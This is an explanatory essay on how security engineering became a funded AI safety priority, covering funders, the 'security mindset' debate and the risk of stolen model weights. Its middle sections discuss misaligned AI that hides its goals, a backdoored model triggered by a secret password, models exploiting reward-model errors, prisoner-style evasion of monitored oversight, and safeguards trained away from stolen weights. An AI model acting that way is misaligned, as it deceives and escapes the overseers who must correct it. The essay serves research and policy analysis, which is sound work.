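# How security engineering became a funded priority in AI safety

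## Information security, and who pays for AI safety work

Information security is the work of keeping unauthorized people from reading, altering or disabling information and the systems that hold it. Security engineering is the part of that work in which engineers design, build and test systems to withstand deliberate attacks. AI safety is a much younger field, in which researchers and policy specialists try to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. For years, people in AI safety admired security engineers, mostly for their habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, but paid for very little security engineering. Starting in 2023, funders began to name it as a priority, recruit for it and pay for it, above all where it protects the trained models of the leading AI companies.

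Security engineering became a funded priority in AI safety partly because of the work security engineers do and partly because of who funds the field, since very few people hold most of the money.

### What security engineers do

A small company might have one valuable file, such as a database of chemical formulas. Three employees need it every day, but nobody is allowed to leave with a copy.

A security engineer starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. The attacker might be a teenager guessing passwords, a competitor who bribes one of the three employees, or an intelligence service that breaks in through the company's software supplier. The company has to choose which of these attackers it will try to stop, since keeping out an intelligence service may cost more than the file is worth.

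The next step is access control, the rules on who may open what. Limiting read permission to the three employees' accounts would not stop the file from being copied, because a computer that can read a file can also write the same bytes somewhere else. The engineer therefore puts the file on its own server. The employees send questions to that server and receive answers, so all three can use the file without being able to open it.

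Everything now depends on that server, so the engineer hardens it. She removes every program it does not need, closes unused network connections, installs fixes promptly, encrypts the disk and the backups, and ensures that no administrator can undo these protections alone. She also sets up an alarm for unusual traffic. A normal answer takes up a few kilobytes, so if the server starts sending out gigabytes in the middle of the night, the alarm should reach someone with the authority to disconnect it. Then she hires people to try to steal the file, which is called penetration testing or red-teaming and often reveals weaknesses she missed. The testers may ignore the server and find last month's backup on an unencrypted drive. Or they may ask so many questions that they can rebuild most of the file from the answers, and the engineer then caps the number of questions and repeats the test.

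These measures inconvenience the three employees, who can no longer browse the file or work on it on a train. A good part of a security engineer's job is settling how much of that inconvenience the company will accept.

### Model weights

An AI company's most valuable file, which holds its model's weights, poses much the same problem. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of these weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights, and chose them over other targets because they combine all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

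Running a trained model costs very little compared with training it. RAND estimates the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, with about four tokens to every three words. (Its conversion to $0.0065 "per word" looks like a slip for per thousand words.) At that price, the amount reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

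The thief also needs computers to run the model on and the model's architecture, the plan that determines how the weights fit together. RAND does not count on the architecture as a barrier, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. With both, the thief can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. The maker still has its own copy but cannot recall the stolen one. Guarding a copy of an open-weight model serves no purpose, because anyone may download the weights.

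The chemical company's solution carries over fairly well. Most people who use a model, including most people inside the company, never need to read the weights themselves, and RAND proposes interfaces that let them use the model while making the weights hard to copy. The weights of a leading model also run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than a stolen password list. But paying customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour, which rules out the simplest protection, keeping it on a machine with no network connection. The RAND study describes 38 distinct attack routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations.

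### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the organization as having worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants to be made with the couple's money. Good Ventures sometimes declines a recommendation, but a fairly small group of programme officers has had a great deal of say over what counts as fundable AI safety work.

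Coefficient Giving's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the field's philanthropic funding as concentrated in Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and asks other donors to correct those two funders' blind spots. The organization also admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety work more worthwhile. Because funding was so concentrated, a discipline that its programme officers overlooked could not easily find money elsewhere.

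Funding has grown quickly. In spring 2025, Open Philanthropy's programme page *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gave a running total of more than 320 grants and $450 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The Coefficient Giving figures combine technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up institutions), so they do not show how much went to security or whether its share rose with the total.

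Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running survey by a small grantmaking platform, compares the main funders as of November 2026. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $409M | $1B |
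| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026) | Individual donors | $1.2M | $4M |
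| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two funds. The funders are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was for years the vehicle of one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It was once the clearest alternative to Moskovitz's money, but now gets much of its funding from him, including $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round.

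AI companies fund safety work through grants, which they make alone or together. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies. The fund raised just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation may give far more. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, though Manifund could still find no published list of recipients that November.

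The companies also pay their own security staff, and this money has never depended on philanthropists. RAND points out that firms have always had a commercial motive to guard their models. The usual argument for using charitable money to help rich companies protect their own property is that the public may lose more from a theft than the company does, so a company that buys only the security its own losses justify will buy too little.

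Government grants are small by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute offers up to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme that gives universities awards of about $1.5 million over a year to study how to interpret, control and test AI systems.

### What Open Philanthropy set out to fund

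Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015. One of its early steps was to contribute $1,186,000 to a call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies (Coefficient Giving, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, 2017). In 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization hoped to fund groups already working on the problem, technical research on preventing accidents, independent analysis of strategy and policy, and what he called pipeline building, which meant fellowships and similar programmes for people who understood both machine learning and its risks. He also left room for other opportunities.

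Information security is not on the list, even though Karnofsky worried about misuse and wrote of powerful AI falling into "the wrong hands", which security engineers work to prevent. But he also stressed that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of 2016. If no existing model was dangerous, a thief could not yet do great harm with one, and a funder short of staff time had some reason to prioritize other work. Security's absence from the plan therefore doesn't show that anyone had considered it and turned it down.

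In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen describe the early years in similar terms: academic research, new institutions to study possible policies, and a supply of trained people. They call this "AI safety and security" work, a label that is absent from the title of Karnofsky's plan and makes the early programme sound closer to security than it was. Their current priorities include information security, as a way to stop dangerous systems from spreading unintentionally. However, it appears in a list of research that the organization finds valuable and has funded in part, so its inclusion does not prove that any particular grant exists.

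### Three activities with one name

"AI security" covers at least three kinds of work, and they have different customers.

Lab security protects an AI company's own weights, secrets, staff and facilities, and would be familiar work to the engineer with the chemical database. Cyber evaluation measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or help people do so. It produces test scores and doesn't directly protect anything. Cyber defence protects everybody else's software and systems, often with AI tools. Coefficient Giving's grants include an example of each. For lab security, it supported RAND's work on threats to model weights. For cyber evaluation, it paid for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests from Stanford University that evaluators run on new models before release. For cyber defence, it backed Theorem, a company that develops mathematical methods for checking that AI-written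 code does what it should. Zaremba's "cyber-resilience" is also cyber defence, since he has in mind organizations that cannot afford to protect themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

Counting grants by label can overstate the funding for security engineering. The AI Safety Fund issued a request for proposals under the heading "Cybersecurity", and the Frontier Model Forum then announced eleven projects. At least two are cyber evaluation. One at Morgan State University compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and one at the University of Illinois assesses the risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. The projects' titles suggest that none of the eleven would make an AI company's weights harder to steal.

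People also use "security" to mean stopping ordinary users from persuading a model to give forbidden answers. That is a real problem with its own researchers, but the user never gains access to the weights, and RAND's study excludes misuse of legitimate access.

### Five signs of standing

A discipline has standing with funders when they think they should fund it. Praise is poor evidence of standing because funders can give it without committing any money. Outsiders can look up five other kinds of evidence, but each applies only to the activity that was funded. A grant for Cybench, for example, is evidence of the standing of cyber evaluation but reveals very little about the standing of lab security. None of this evidence shows whether anyone's systems became safer.

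- Named funding calls. A funder publishes an invitation to apply, and security appears in it by name. There are degrees of this. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing for people who want to build up the field, mentions information security as one eligible subject next to technical research, governance and economics, which is a weaker sign than a call for security work alone. Weaker still is a listing for Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, where information security is merely one tag in a row of relevant skills.
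- Grants. Here money has moved, or a funder has committed it, for a stated purpose. The purpose can be hard to trace: the funding note in the RAND study credits only "gifts from RAND supporters", and one has to turn to Coefficient Giving's own account to learn that it supported RAND's work on weight security.
- Staff posts. An employer advertises a security job and, better, fills it. AI safety organizations were looking for security specialists as early as 2018, years before the large grants, so an advertisement by itself may show only that somebody wanted an expert.
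- Organizations. People found a company or nonprofit whose main business is the security of advanced AI, and it finds enough customers or donors to last. Irregular is one such company.
- Training programmes. Somebody pays to turn out more specialists of this particular kind. General courses in AI safety do not qualify, even when a few of their graduates end up in security jobs.

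## The "security mindset" as a borrowed way of thinking

Writers on AI risk took the phrase "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and popular security writer. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) described opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave it. He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while good security professionals can't help noticing how to make them fail. *Wired* had published the essay five days earlier as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*.

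Schneier guessed that the security mindset was much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. But he thought anyone could practise it, and he admired a University of Washington course whose students wrote security reviews of traffic lights and dorm rooms. Some readers objected that any good engineer already thinks about failure. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failure, such as lightning hitting a power line, while security professionals study failures that someone causes on purpose. AI researchers later argued over much the same distinction, because it is not obvious which kind of failure an AI system produces.

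*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply that the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote the same month for the blog of CITP, a Princeton policy centre, added that engineers should close a security hole without first working out whether it is dangerous. Companies had been sending automated email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have tried to work out beforehand which replies might be dangerous, but Felten argued that an engineer who relies on such foresight is safe only if she is cleverer than everyone who might attack.

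### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

In November 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In this fictional dialogue, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky based on these two essays, a philanthropist named Amber questions a computer security professional named Coral.

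Amber wonders why security needs its own specialists, since every programmer tries to stop programs from misbehaving. Coral replies that a program that accepts one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input is a bad one about once in 10²³⁰⁰ tries, and a program that handles a billion random inputs a second will not encounter one before the universe ends. An attacker who understands the program may still find one. Coral adds that the attacker's ill will matters less than the fact that something is searching for bad inputs. The application to AI depends entirely on this point.

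Yudkowsky then divides Schneier's mindset into two skills, a distinction he acknowledges is his own. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The second, which he considers deeper and much rarer, is asking what assumptions the system's safety depends on and redesigning it to depend on fewer.

His example is a computer that must check users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He might then encrypt that key too and hide a second one. The extra keys add little, because an attacker who can read the disk directly probably gets all of them at once, and each new piece of hiding code may contain the bug that lets her in. However many keys he adds, the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so.

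The better design is never to store the passwords. The computer keeps only a hash of each one, a string that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the results. Someone who reads the file finds nothing they can log in with, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. The engineer still protects the file in case the hash function turns out to be weak, and mixes a random string (a "salt") into each password before hashing so that nobody can use a precomputed table of hashes for common passwords.

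The system's security does depend on the passwords being hard to guess, and Coral wants that belief written as facts that someone could check. Instead of "Nobody can guess the password," she prefers to say that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning roughly 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The second claim holds because the system refuses attempts less than a second apart, and the attacker gives up within a month and has fewer than 300,000 connections open at once. Together, these limits allow just under 800 billion tries, which is below a trillion.

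The trillion-try limit holds only at the login screen, though. An attacker who has copied the file of hashes can guess on her own machines, where nothing enforces a one-second delay. A thousand processors making a billion guesses a second each would run through every 50-bit password in about twenty minutes. The limit therefore depends on nobody having read the file, and hashing was supposed to remove that dependence. A list of imagined attacks could easily miss this, whereas a reviewer can check assumptions that are written out.

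Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He had suggested measuring how fast such a system improves itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. Someone replied that it was unlikely to improve that quickly. Yudkowsky thought safety should not depend on a guess about speed, so the system should halt after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval.

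### Optimization in place of an attacker

*AI safety mindset*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital, develops Coral's remark about searching. Anyone who gives an AI an objective and expects good results is claiming that no bad outcome scores higher on that objective. A powerful optimizer tests that claim because it searches for whatever scores highest.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, suggested that a system rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. But the system could score far better by building a device that sends it an encrypted string of zeros and later reveals the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. The system would have found a strategy its designer missed, much as an attacker finds a flaw the programmer missed, though the system has no malice.

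The page also gives a logical reason for the resemblance. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack the opponent can mount, and no number of failed attacks can prove that the next will fail. On this view, AI safety belongs with cryptography, and researchers should presume that a new proposal is broken until it has survived sustained attack.

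According to the page itself, the analogy has a limit. The AI is not an adversary if everything goes well, and if it becomes one and is much smarter than its makers, security methods probably won't contain it. A good security team can force a government to send burglars instead of reading files over the internet, but a superintelligence might outmatch humans more the way humans outmatch mice. The first line of defence therefore has to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Physical containment, such as a concrete bunker rigged with explosives, may or may not be worth the money as a backup.

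One commenter on Arbital thought the page conflated two worries. In the first, people optimize a system for some goal and regret it when the system achieves that goal, as with the compression example. In the second, people train a system for one goal but it pursues another, perhaps while pretending otherwise. The commenter accepted the need for caution about the first but said the page merely asserted that the second was like a security problem. A reply argued that evolution had already produced such a case: it selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans have no explicit drive to do so. A system with the wrong goal might also hide it, and researchers would then need to distrust their own fixes as a cryptographer would.

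The commenter's point about time seems harder to answer. A researcher who closes theoretical holes has less time for ordinary problems, such as the expense of a control method that would make AI a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter guessed that early cryptographers were probably right to look for something workable first and become strict later.

### Christiano's more literal version

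The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the comparison further and made it more practical. He had once thought that securing AI systems was largely unrelated to controlling them, but he came to think that the two sets of problems were basically the same. He argued, in part, that before an AI causes serious trouble on its own, people will probably make one fail on purpose by feeding it inputs that its developers did not expect. If an AI's values differ slightly from its owners', an attacker has a strong reason to create a situation in which the difference matters. Control problems would then appear first as security problems, and researchers could describe them in less exotic terms.

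Christiano's most promising remedy was adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and the developers train the system on what it finds. In the discussion afterward, one critic pointed out that a red team finds only failures that it is clever enough to discover and that its human judges can recognize. Another imagined an AI that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password. Outsiders would never guess the password, so no attack would expose the flaw, but the AI might know what to wait for. Christiano's forecast about timing fails in such a case, even if it holds in most others.

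Still, his version gives researchers work they can do on existing systems. It concerns attacks through a model's inputs, a problem similar to users talking a chatbot into forbidden answers, and the discussion did not cover theft of the model.

### Is anything attacking?

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope questioned whether the borrowed intuitions applied at all. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is strange even to the people who work in it. For example, engineers can often swap components of a neural network and barely change what it does, which they could not safely do with a rocket. He therefore expected intuitions from other fields to mislead people about machine learning.

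Pope argued more specifically that alignment research normally has no opponent. A defence that stops 99% of new cyberattacks soon stops hardly any, because attackers study it and adapt. But a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time keeps working 99% of the time, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, does not look for a way around the method. Pope granted that users attack chatbots, but argued that ChatGPT in early 2023 was not trying to break its own rules. He added that people are not perfectly robust either, since enough pain or exhaustion would make almost anyone behave badly, and that nobody would raise a child with a security mindset.

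Defenders of the analogy replied that the AI produced by training may be an adversary, even though the training procedure is not. Pope agreed that a security mindset would suit anyone facing a misaligned AI. They still disagreed about how often training produces one, which reasoning about computer security can't settle. His critics thought that most choices of training goal and data would fail to produce an aligned system, and that succeeding required a security mindset from the start. Pope thought that far more choices would work, and pointed to how well models trained on large amounts of text pick up what people mean from limited instruction.

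*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, suggests how pressure can arise without an enemy. Many alignment methods use helper models to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a helper learns to predict which answers people will like, and training rewards the main model for answers the helper scores highly. Some of those answers may score well because they exploit the helper's mistakes. FAR.AI rates the main model's incentive to exploit them as high and its ability as medium, and notes that the "adversary" might be only the fairly stupid training procedure. Pope is right that gradient descent isn't plotting anything, but it may still find the helper's weak spots.

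A forum post from late 2019, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, had met a similar objection. The post compared overseeing an AI to guarding prisoners at work. If the guards can see into one office block, the prisoners work better there and dig their tunnel from the next. One reply was that developers wouldn't need security against a powerful opponent if they avoided creating one. They would need a very low rate of accidental failure, because a single accident might create the opponent. This reply seems to be a better description of the problem than either Pope's or Yudkowsky's. It also challenges Pope's 99%, since a 1% failure rate, though excellent for a spam filter, is alarming if each failure is an AI that works against its makers.

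### Who has the mindset?

Yudkowsky's companion dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is more about people than designs. Amber has now invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones", which will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works, and Amber hopes Coral will give him some tips.

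Coral thinks tips are useless to Topaz. She puts the odds against his building secure drones at 1,000,000 to 1. If her advice improved his odds fivefold, they would still be 200,000 to 1 against, and his chance of success would rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a project with a 15% chance to about 47%. Plotted on a graph, the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat for hopeless projects and steep in the middle, so effort spent on a hopeless project is mostly wasted. An adviser appointed by the investors would not save Topaz either, because she would have to win an argument every time she wanted something inconvenient. Coral thinks the project needs a cofounder with the security mindset, and that building securely will take at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less.

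The million-to-one figure is part of a story, and Yudkowsky offers no data for it. One critic brought up PayPal, which succeeded largely by getting good at fighting fraud, a problem its founders had not expected. The same critic disputed Coral's claim that every exposed part of a secure operating system has to be robust. Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs in separate compartments, depends mainly on the small layer of software that separates them. A defender of the dialogue replied that MIRI's researchers also looked for designs that rely on fewer trusted parts. He conceded that Yudkowsky had given little evidence for his suggestion that many people cannot learn the deeper skill.

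The dialogues also contain no test of who has the mindset. In the first, Amber asks how Coral knows that she isn't just flattering herself. Coral doesn't answer the question and worries instead about readers who are too modest to try. In the second, she says that people with the mindset can spot those who lack it, but that ordinary investors cannot. These investors admire websites that demand a capital letter and a number in every password, which Coral considers a sign that nobody competent was in charge. If she is right, outsiders have no way to check whether someone has the mindset.

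One reader suggested security competitions, but another doubted that they measure anything useful, since competitions are a poor way to hire programmers. A third described a medical equipment company that had made a loyal in-house developer its head of security. The reader didn't mention any special talent, but said the company sent him to training courses and hacker conferences for some years, until he could judge consultants' work and hire real specialists. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a way for an organization without the mindset to acquire some of it, which Coral had made sound nearly impossible.

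Academic researchers have been more cautious in defining the mindset. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe is especially advantageous in their work, which leaves open whether they are right.

Arbital proposes a test, adapted from Schneier, that anyone who claims expertise should show what they have broken. At MIRI, new researchers had to write a short program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if run on an impossibly powerful computer. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would actually do. A strong candidate was someone who could find the flaw in other people's proposals.

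One could object that this test gives people credit for announcing failures but doesn't count their false alarms. In computer security, a false alarm is fairly easy to expose because someone can try the attack and see whether it works. Pope argued that this is why breaking things counts as expertise there, and that alignment has no equally clear sign of failure. The page partly anticipates his argument, since it calls for flaws that a researcher can demonstrate decisively, preferably in mathematics. But a proof about an idealized program doesn't show that a real model will behave the same way, and it may take decades before anyone can check a prediction that a future system will fail.

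Even ordinary security has a version of this problem. A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention observed that banks know their defences are loose but operate anyway, with fraud making up a small fraction of their costs each year. The commenter argued that if the experts' alarm were justified, the financial system should be about to collapse. Another reader answered that many small holes are a reason to doubt one's estimate of the worst case, and that other people's calm proves little if nobody pays them to worry. Both could be right about banks, which can reimburse a customer, but Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that nobody can repair after the first serious failure.

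### What was borrowed

The dialogues and the Arbital page borrowed from security a style of reasoning and the practice of designers showing their schemes to outsiders and inviting attacks. It is harder to say whether they also called for security's practitioners, standards or research funding.

The two dialogues came close to recommending that AI companies hire security staff. Coral tells ordinary programmers to have a security professional check their reasoning and then to listen to what the professional says. For a new secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Since Yudkowsky meant the lesson to apply to AGI, a reader could conclude that an AI company should give security professionals similar authority to find bad assumptions in the AI's design. But neither dialogue has anyone guarding the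 company's servers, and Arbital mentions American and Chinese government hackers only as examples of strong opponents. A 2019 career post that mentioned the security mindset was aimed at security specialists.

Standards come up mainly as things a competent person already knows, like hashing passwords and limiting login attempts. Coral recommends looking up the usual precautions for a simple system, but she says a novel system has no established practices to look up. Yudkowsky considered AGI as novel as anything he could think of.

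He also did not ask anyone to fund security research, which is a little odd, because Amber is a funder in both dialogues, first as a philanthropist and then as an investor, and she keeps asking what she can do. When she proposes backing a safer rival to Mr. Topaz, Coral warns that more money would probably go to another Mr. Topaz, since neither Amber nor her friends could tell the difference.

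## Why stolen model weights came to count as a catastrophic risk

By 2019, people in AI safety were also arguing that AI companies' servers needed guarding because the theft of a powerful enough model's weights could harm people far outside the company. This argument gave funders a reason to care about ordinary security work, which the mindset alone had not given them.

### The argument in 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy but were giving their own views, made the argument in a 2019 post about careers in information security. They expected states and others to attack the leading AI projects with growing skill and resources to steal their technology. Unless very good security teams stopped these attacks, malicious or incautious people might be the first to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. Races between AI projects might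 also become less stable. Developers would then deploy in a hurry, with too little time for alignment research (work on making AI do what its makers intend) or for checking that their systems were robust.

Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but copying and running it costs little.
2. A thief can run the copy without its maker's safeguards.
3. Someone reckless, who could never have built the model, may therefore deploy it first.
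4. Developers who fear theft will hurry, which leaves less time for safety work.

Zabel and Muehlhauser called this a common view among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, though they said these people disagreed about the details and the relative size of the risks. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not estimate how likely a theft was. Their main purpose was to recruit security specialists.

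They also mentioned that some researchers thought a security mindset was important for alignment research, but listed this as a separate use for security expertise. Only the theft argument was a reason to have people defend a company's computers.

### Karnofsky's four-part plan

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagined a race between cautious developers, who worry that AI may act against its makers' intentions, and incautious ones, who mainly want to deploy it for their own gain. If the cautious developers move too fast, they may cause a catastrophe themselves. If they move too slowly, someone less careful builds powerful systems first. Ideally, the cautious developers would have the more powerful systems and could take their time making the situation safer, but a thief who stole their model weights could erase that lead at once.

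In 2023, Karnofsky made information security one of four parts of what he called a playbook. The others were alignment research, safety standards backed by monitoring, and a successful, careful AI company. He avoided the word "plan" because he thought each part could help even if the others went badly.

Karnofsky explained his views on security to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose largest financial supporter was Open Philanthropy. A thief who takes the weights can train the model further, undoing whatever its makers did to make it behave. Karnofsky didn't expect companies to become impossible to rob, but he thought it worthwhile to make a state spend more money, take more risks and wait longer to steal the weights. Once AI systems are very powerful, he argued, their owner could do a lot in a few extra months, and might have a better system by the time the theft succeeds.

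Security also supports the other parts of the playbook, because a company that follows a safety standard and holds back a dangerous model achieves much less if someone steals the model and deploys it. Karnofsky sketched one standard for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own. A company could deploy such a model only with strong assurances of security, which outside penetration testers would check.

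But security was also the part that would help least on its own. Karnofsky could describe a success in each of the other three that would put humanity in a very good position even if everything else went poorly. His only such example for security was rather far-fetched, with someone building an environment secure enough to contain a misaligned AI more capable than people.

Karnofsky thought the effective altruism community, which supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, had "kind of screwed up by not emphasising security more". But he wasn't sure things would have gone better with many security specialists and only a few people working on alignment. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he urged AI companies to build stronger security than commercial incentives would call for. He warned that this could take years, and suggested hiring some people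 just to experiment with unusual setups that might become necessary later.

Karnofsky had a personal interest in the companies he was advising. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and had equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later took a job at Anthropic, which he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

### The LLaMA leak

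In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its large language model LLaMA. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing system BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. Fortune (2023) repeated a description of this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

In August 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, used the LLaMA leak to argue for regulation in the Washington Post article *Here's a simple way to regulate powerful AI models*. He wrote that at least two researchers had abused Meta's trust and that Meta had been unable to get the model off the internet. Matheny considered LLaMA relatively harmless, although criminals might use it for spear-phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to their victims). He argued that the loss of a more capable model would be much worse, and he proposed government oversight of AI hardware, training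 and deployment.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a company cannot recall its weights once they are public, but it is weak evidence about theft. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, pointed out that Meta had been giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and had planned to release it openly anyway. He did not think the leak was a major security event. Meta itself made the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, widely available in July 2023, a month before Matheny's article.

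Two American senators were more concerned. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, includes a letter in which they question the word "leak", since Meta must have expected its LLaMA model to spread. The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and why it had not let them use the model through an interface or on Meta's own machines. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note impersonating someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

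If the senators were right, Meta had put hardly any guardrails on LLaMA, so the leak provides only limited evidence about safeguards. That weakens the lesson Nevo thought people had learned from it, which was that guardrails added to a finished model don't work because others can train them away.

### Copying the model and removing its safeguards

The cost premise holds up well because a trained model costs little to run. 80,000 Hours once introduced an interview on security by imagining a business that spends $100 million on a product and has it stolen in two seconds. A leading model would take longer to steal, but not long enough to reassure its owner, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

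Running costs can also fall after a model leaks. *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) described how outsiders quickly modified LLaMA until people could create and run models on a laptop.

Karnofsky thought it fairly likely that a thief who had the weights would also have to reproduce much of the surrounding software and the procedures for using the model, which could be difficult. Nevo acknowledged that a thief would need some knowledge of machine learning, but considered such obstacles small compared with the difficulty of producing the weights.

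The premise about safeguards is also sound, since the maker can't monitor a stolen copy or stop the thief from retraining it. But the same is true of a legally downloaded model, so the danger of theft depends on which models people can already get without stealing.

### What a thief gains when similar models are free

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An earlier analysis by the organization had put it at three months.

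Suppose a company releases a model and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later. A thief who steals the weights on release day and runs them immediately gets a four-month advantage over someone who waits for the open-weight model. If the theft and setup take two months, the advantage shrinks to two months. Once the open-weight model is available, the stolen weights are worth little more than the ones anyone can download.

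The four-month estimate is uncertain. Epoch also measured the gap as 8 points on its index of model capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. On benchmarks whose questions are not public, open models appear to be roughly eight to ten months behind. If the lag is nine months, the thief in the example who acts promptly would gain nine months and the slower one seven.

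A thief gains more from stealing a model when companies are withholding something. A company may finish a model well before releasing it, and a thief who steals it before release also gains that time. Developers might also all withhold the same capability, perhaps because it would help someone make a biological weapon. The thief then keeps the advantage for as long as they withhold it, because no free equivalent becomes available.

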